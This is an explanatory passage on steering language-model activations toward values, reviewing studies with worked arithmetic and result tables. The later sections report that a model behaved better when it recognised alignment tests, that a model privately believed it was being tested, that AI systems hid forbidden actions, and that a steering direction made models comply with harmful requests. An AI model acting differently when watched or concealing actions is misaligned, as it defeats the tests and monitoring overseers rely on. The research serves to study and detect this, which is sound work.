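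$$\mathbf{v}=\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{expressed}}-\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{not expressed}}$$

Later, while the model is answering a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of this direction to its activations at that layer:

$$\mathbf{a}'=\mathbf{a}+\alpha\mathbf{v}$$

In this method, which researchers call steering, the remaining layers compute the answer from $\mathbf{a}'$. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the model harder toward the value, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away.

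A real layer has thousands of activations, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two answers that favour honesty have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two answers that don't favour it have activations (1, 2) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the direction is the difference between them, (3, 1). If the model's activations are (1, 2) as it begins to advise the user about her friend's expenses, steering with $\alpha = 1$ adds the direction to them, giving (4, 3).

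The second number also changes, although it may have nothing to do with honesty. If the honest answers happened to be longer, or were more often about offices, the direction includes that difference too. Averaging over many answers removes random differences, but not those that regularly occur with the value.

### Values with and without a prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* applied this method to Schwartz's ten values. The researchers took 26,334 opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and had models answer them both without special instructions and with a prompt that said the model held a certain value, such as stimulation, and defined it. They then used GPT-4o-mini to identify which answers expressed the value. This gave two directions for each value, one from unprompted answers and one from prompted answers.

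The two directions for a value pointed partly the same way. To test whether the rest of each direction mattered, the researchers removed the overlap. For the unprompted direction $\mathbf{v}_u$ and the prompted direction $\mathbf{v}_p$, the remainder is

$$\mathbf{v}_u-\frac{\mathbf{v}_u\cdot\mathbf{v}_p}{\mathbf{v}_p\cdot\mathbf{v}_p}\,\mathbf{v}_p$$

If $\mathbf{v}_u$ is (3, 1) and $\mathbf{v}_p$ is (2, 4), the fraction is 10/20, and the remainder is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). The remainder is at right angles to the prompted direction, so adding it doesn't move the model along that direction.

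The researchers added each direction to Qwen2.5 7B and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire, which has a six-point scale. The table shows how much the score for the target value rose, averaged over the ten values.

| Direction added | English | Chinese | Spanish | French | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 1.86 | 1.37 | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.29 |
| Prompted | 2.44 | 1.49 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.95 |
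| Unprompted, overlap removed | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 1.28 | −0.58 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.31 | 0.99 | 1.96 | 1.89 | 1.96 |

Without the overlap, the unprompted direction lost most of its effect and the prompted one kept most of its own, so a prompt seems to add something that ordinary answers lack. This difference nearly disappeared when the model answered the questionnaire in its own words and GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10. In that test, the two directions without the overlap raised scores by 0.48 and 0.52 on average, about half as much as the full directions. The gains on the six-point scale are also somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same questionnaire to choose the layer and the strength.

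The directions came from English text but also worked in the other four languages, and better in Spanish and French than in English, so they can't depend only on English words. The researchers conclude that the directions capture meaning that is independent of language. However, a direction that just promotes words for achievement in several languages would transfer too, and the researchers found that the prompted remainder made names for the value and translations of those names more probable.

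Results from text-based adventure games are harder to explain as a change in vocabulary, because the model has to choose actions. Adding the power direction made Qwen seek power more and commit more ethical violations, and adding the benevolence direction reduced both.

Steering with the part found only in the unprompted direction produced more varied wording than steering with the part found only in the prompted direction. In answers to dilemmas, 40 percent of two-word sequences were distinct with the unprompted part, compared with 20 percent with the prompted part. For achievement, the frequent words were "provide" and "consider" with the unprompted part and "achieve" and "excellence" with the prompted part. Unsteered models also gave less varied answers when a prompt named a value.

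The prompted part also seems to include obedience. For each value, the researchers subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476. Identical directions score 1, and unrelated directions among Qwen's 3,584 activations would score close to 0. Adding the average of the ten differences made models follow instructions about grammatical gender in translation more often and comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. It hardly helped with strict formatting rules, which the models seemed unable to follow anyway.

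The same expressed value can therefore come from partly different mechanisms. Two copies of a model might both tell the user to report her friend, one with no instructions and the other because its operator's prompt says the model values honesty. The second copy may partly be obeying its prompt, and if so, a competing instruction from the user might change its advice more easily. The finding also strengthens the suspicion that some of the value neurons Su and colleagues found with role-play prompts just help the model follow such prompts.

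The researchers call values that a model expresses without being prompted to "intrinsic", which is a strong word for what they measured. Almost any model that answers a question about burglar alarms will express the value of security, whatever its priorities. Answers that express security will therefore tend to come from different questions than answers that don't, so the direction for security may partly represent the topic.

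### Keeping the topic the same

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, asked GPT-4o for texts that did or didn't express security. The two groups shared only three of their 25 most frequent context words. The security texts were full of words like "online", "digital" and "financial", so a direction built from the two groups would partly represent computers and money.

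Their method, ConVA, uses matched pairs instead. GPT-4o writes a text in which someone acts on the value, then rewrites it so that the person does the opposite, keeping the setting, pronouns and sentence structure as similar as possible. With these pairs, 17 of the 25 words were common to both groups, and many of the others, such as "safe" and "unpredictability", concerned the value itself. About 100 pairs per value were enough. Three people checked a sample of 200 texts and judged at least 95 percent suitable.

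ConVA doesn't subtract averages. It trains a probe on the activations, with weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$, and takes the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest, $\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{w}/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$. It then adds only as much of $\mathbf{v}$ as the probe needs to reach a chosen probability $P_0$ that the text expresses the value:

$$\epsilon=\frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0}-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}-b}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}$$

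The numerator is how far the probe's score falls short. If the score is already high enough, ConVA adds nothing. It makes this adjustment at every token and in most layers where the probe is accurate, skipping the last five because changes there made the text less fluent.

Jin and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B to choose between an action that fits a value and one that doesn't. Three people judged whether the answers put the value first. Their judgements gave average success rates of 38 percent for a role-play prompt, 49 percent for difference in means and 83 percent for ConVA. ConVA did worse without the matched pairs that control the context, so that control helps. The comparison with difference in means is weaker evidence about which method finds the better direction, because ConVA also adjusts how strongly it steers the model at each token.

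The pairs may not have removed all of the unwanted context. Jin and colleagues checked which words the security direction made most probable near the end of Llama 3 8B. The top ten included "security", "diligence" and "awareness", but also two forms of "installing", which suggests that some of the computing sense remained. For benevolence, most of the recognisable words were forms of "volunteer", a fairly narrow idea of kindness.

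Constant steering also lowered Llama 2's score on four MMLU subjects from 47.6 to 27.2 percent, when guessing would give about 25. ConVA therefore has a gate, a separate classifier that turns the steering on only for questions related to values. With the gate, the score was 45.5 percent. The gate protects the score mainly by keeping the steering off for MMLU questions, so the result doesn't show that the model remains competent when the steering is on, as it would be when a user asks whether to report a friend. Jin and colleagues checked that the steered answers were fluent, but a fluent answer can still be wrong about the situation.

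Researchers have also compared the directions with one another. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* reports that the parts shared by the prompted and unprompted directions matched the four groups in Schwartz's circle fairly well (0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match). Jin and colleagues found that values in the same group had similar directions in Llama 2, but so did security and self-direction, which Schwartz places in opposing groups. Neither result shows which values the model prioritizes. The directions of a model trained on a lot of text about human values could follow Schwartz's arrangement just because people write about values that way.

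### Moving models across the cultural map

Dang and colleagues used difference in means to move models across the Inglehart–Welzel map. They worked with 600 workplace, family and legal dilemmas, half for building the directions and half for testing. Each dilemma has two options, A and B, in random order. In place of a written reply, the researchers read the scores from which the model calculates the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". If $z_+$ is the score for the more secular or self-expressive option and $z_-$ the score for the other, the measure is

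$$P=\frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+}+e^{z_-}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, $P$ is 0.73.

Using the probabilities of answers A and B avoids some problems with direct survey questions. When a prompt gave Llama 3.2 3B a detailed profile of someone from the target country, it refused to answer 30 percent of the survey questions, and 40 percent of Qwen3 4B's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. Dang and colleagues describe the probabilities as revealing latent preferences, but they are still outputs. The model calculates them last, and the program draws the reply from them. They give more detail than a single reply but don't show the mechanism any more directly. The measure also ignores every answer except A and B. If a model gives A 2 percent, B 1 percent and the openings of various refusals 97 percent, $P$ could be 0.67, which looks like a clear preference.

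To build a direction, the researchers paired each situation with each of its two options, subtracted the activations for one pairing from those for the other, and averaged the differences. They made one direction for each axis of the map and added it in four layers. They tried to bring the two models, together with Gemma 3 4B, closer to the survey positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. These are the distances from India:

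| Model | Unchanged | Country profile in prompt | Profile and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.66 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.59 | 2.40 | 0.63 |

Steering helped two models a lot and Llama only a little. It didn't always help, since Gemma was closer to Denmark with the profile alone (1.19) than with both the profile and steering (1.63). Scores on a general knowledge test fell by up to 8 points.

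The small distances in the last column are partly due to tuning. For each model and country, the researchers chose the strength that brought the model closest to that country on practice dilemmas.

Steering the models along one axis also moved them along the other. Without a country prompt, the ratio of movement on the untargeted axis to movement on the targeted one was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Adding the country profile lowered Llama's ratio to 0.53 but barely changed the other two. A developer who uses this method to make a model take religion more seriously may also change how willing it is to trust strangers or sign petitions.

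Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and suggest that it mirrors human societies, where countries' positions on the two axes correlate at 0.474. That is plausible, but if the axes have similar spreads, a country one unit higher on one axis would on average be only about half a unit higher on the other, which is a weaker link than in the models. Some of the link may also come from how the researchers calculated the coordinates, because in a factor analysis of all ten questions, a change in answers about religion can shift both coordinates. Another reason for doubt is that answers to four of the ten survey questions did not significantly predict Vietnamese respondents' choices in the dilemmas.

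### Whether the model normally uses the direction

As with edits to neurons, a model's ordinary answers may not depend on a direction that can change them. One reason for doubt is the size of the push. The main steering tests in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* used $\alpha = 4$, which adds four times the average gap between answers that express a value and answers that don't. In the two-number example, this would move a typical answer that doesn't favour honesty from (1, 1) to (13, 5), far past the honest average of (4, 2). The real push may be less extreme, because activations at single tokens vary more than averages do. But the researchers chose the strength for its effect on answers and because it did little harm to general ability, not to match ordinary use.

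ConVA's success against hostile prompts is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violates a value, and the steering worked about as well as it did without that instruction. Steering strong enough to override an explicit instruction is useful to a developer who wants control, but it reveals little about what guides the model when it isn't being steered.

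Many different edits can also change a model's answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that the outputs of single neurons can steer open models about as well as directions that need training. If several edits make a model recommend reporting the friend, the success of one edit can't show that the model normally reaches its recommendation that way.

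Variation already in the model is more informative. If an honesty direction normally guides advice, the position of the model's activations along it should predict what the model recommends in new cases, before any edit. Setting that position to the same value in every case should then make the advice depend less on honesty. Karvonen and Marks did something similar for race. They moved the model's representations of all job applicants to one midpoint, and the hiring gaps shrank. Their edit removed a difference that was affecting decisions, whereas the steering experiments on values mostly add one.

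Other language models also did much of the labelling. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers used to find the ten values' directions and judged whether steering worked on dilemmas. If it labels answers that only talk about achievement as preferring achievement, the direction will partly represent such talk, and the same model will count more of it as successful steering. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with people's, and the three people who judged ConVA's answers largely agreed with GPT-4o. The labels are therefore probably not arbitrary, but people can make the same error when an answer praises a value at length.

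Most of the detailed results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues also tested ConVA on models of up to 72 billion and report that it still worked best for most values. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* tested its directions on models of up to 32 billion. Even these larger models are small compared with leading commercial models, whose activations few outsiders can see.

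### Reading and changing activations at Anthropic

Developers can run such experiments on their own largest models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes one that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of the company's existing alignment tests, but it was very good at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. This is better evidence of how the model normally works than most steering results, because the researchers weakened a pattern that the model was already using. However, subtraction can disturb other processing, so the 8 percent is only an estimate of what the tests had missed.

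Another tool turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to describe a set of activations in words and the other to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. The researchers checked such cases with other methods.

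Anthropic now gives priority to practical work of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's team has shifted from trying to fully understand how neural networks work towards research that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way, so people who read its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the growth in unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor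 activations directly.

An investigator could use these tools on the model that approves expense claims. If it approves a claim for an invented dinner, a description of its activations might mention that the claim looked like a test, or that the diner was a friend of the manager. The investigator could then remove the mention of the friendship from the claim, or the matching pattern from the activations, and see whether the model still approves the claim.
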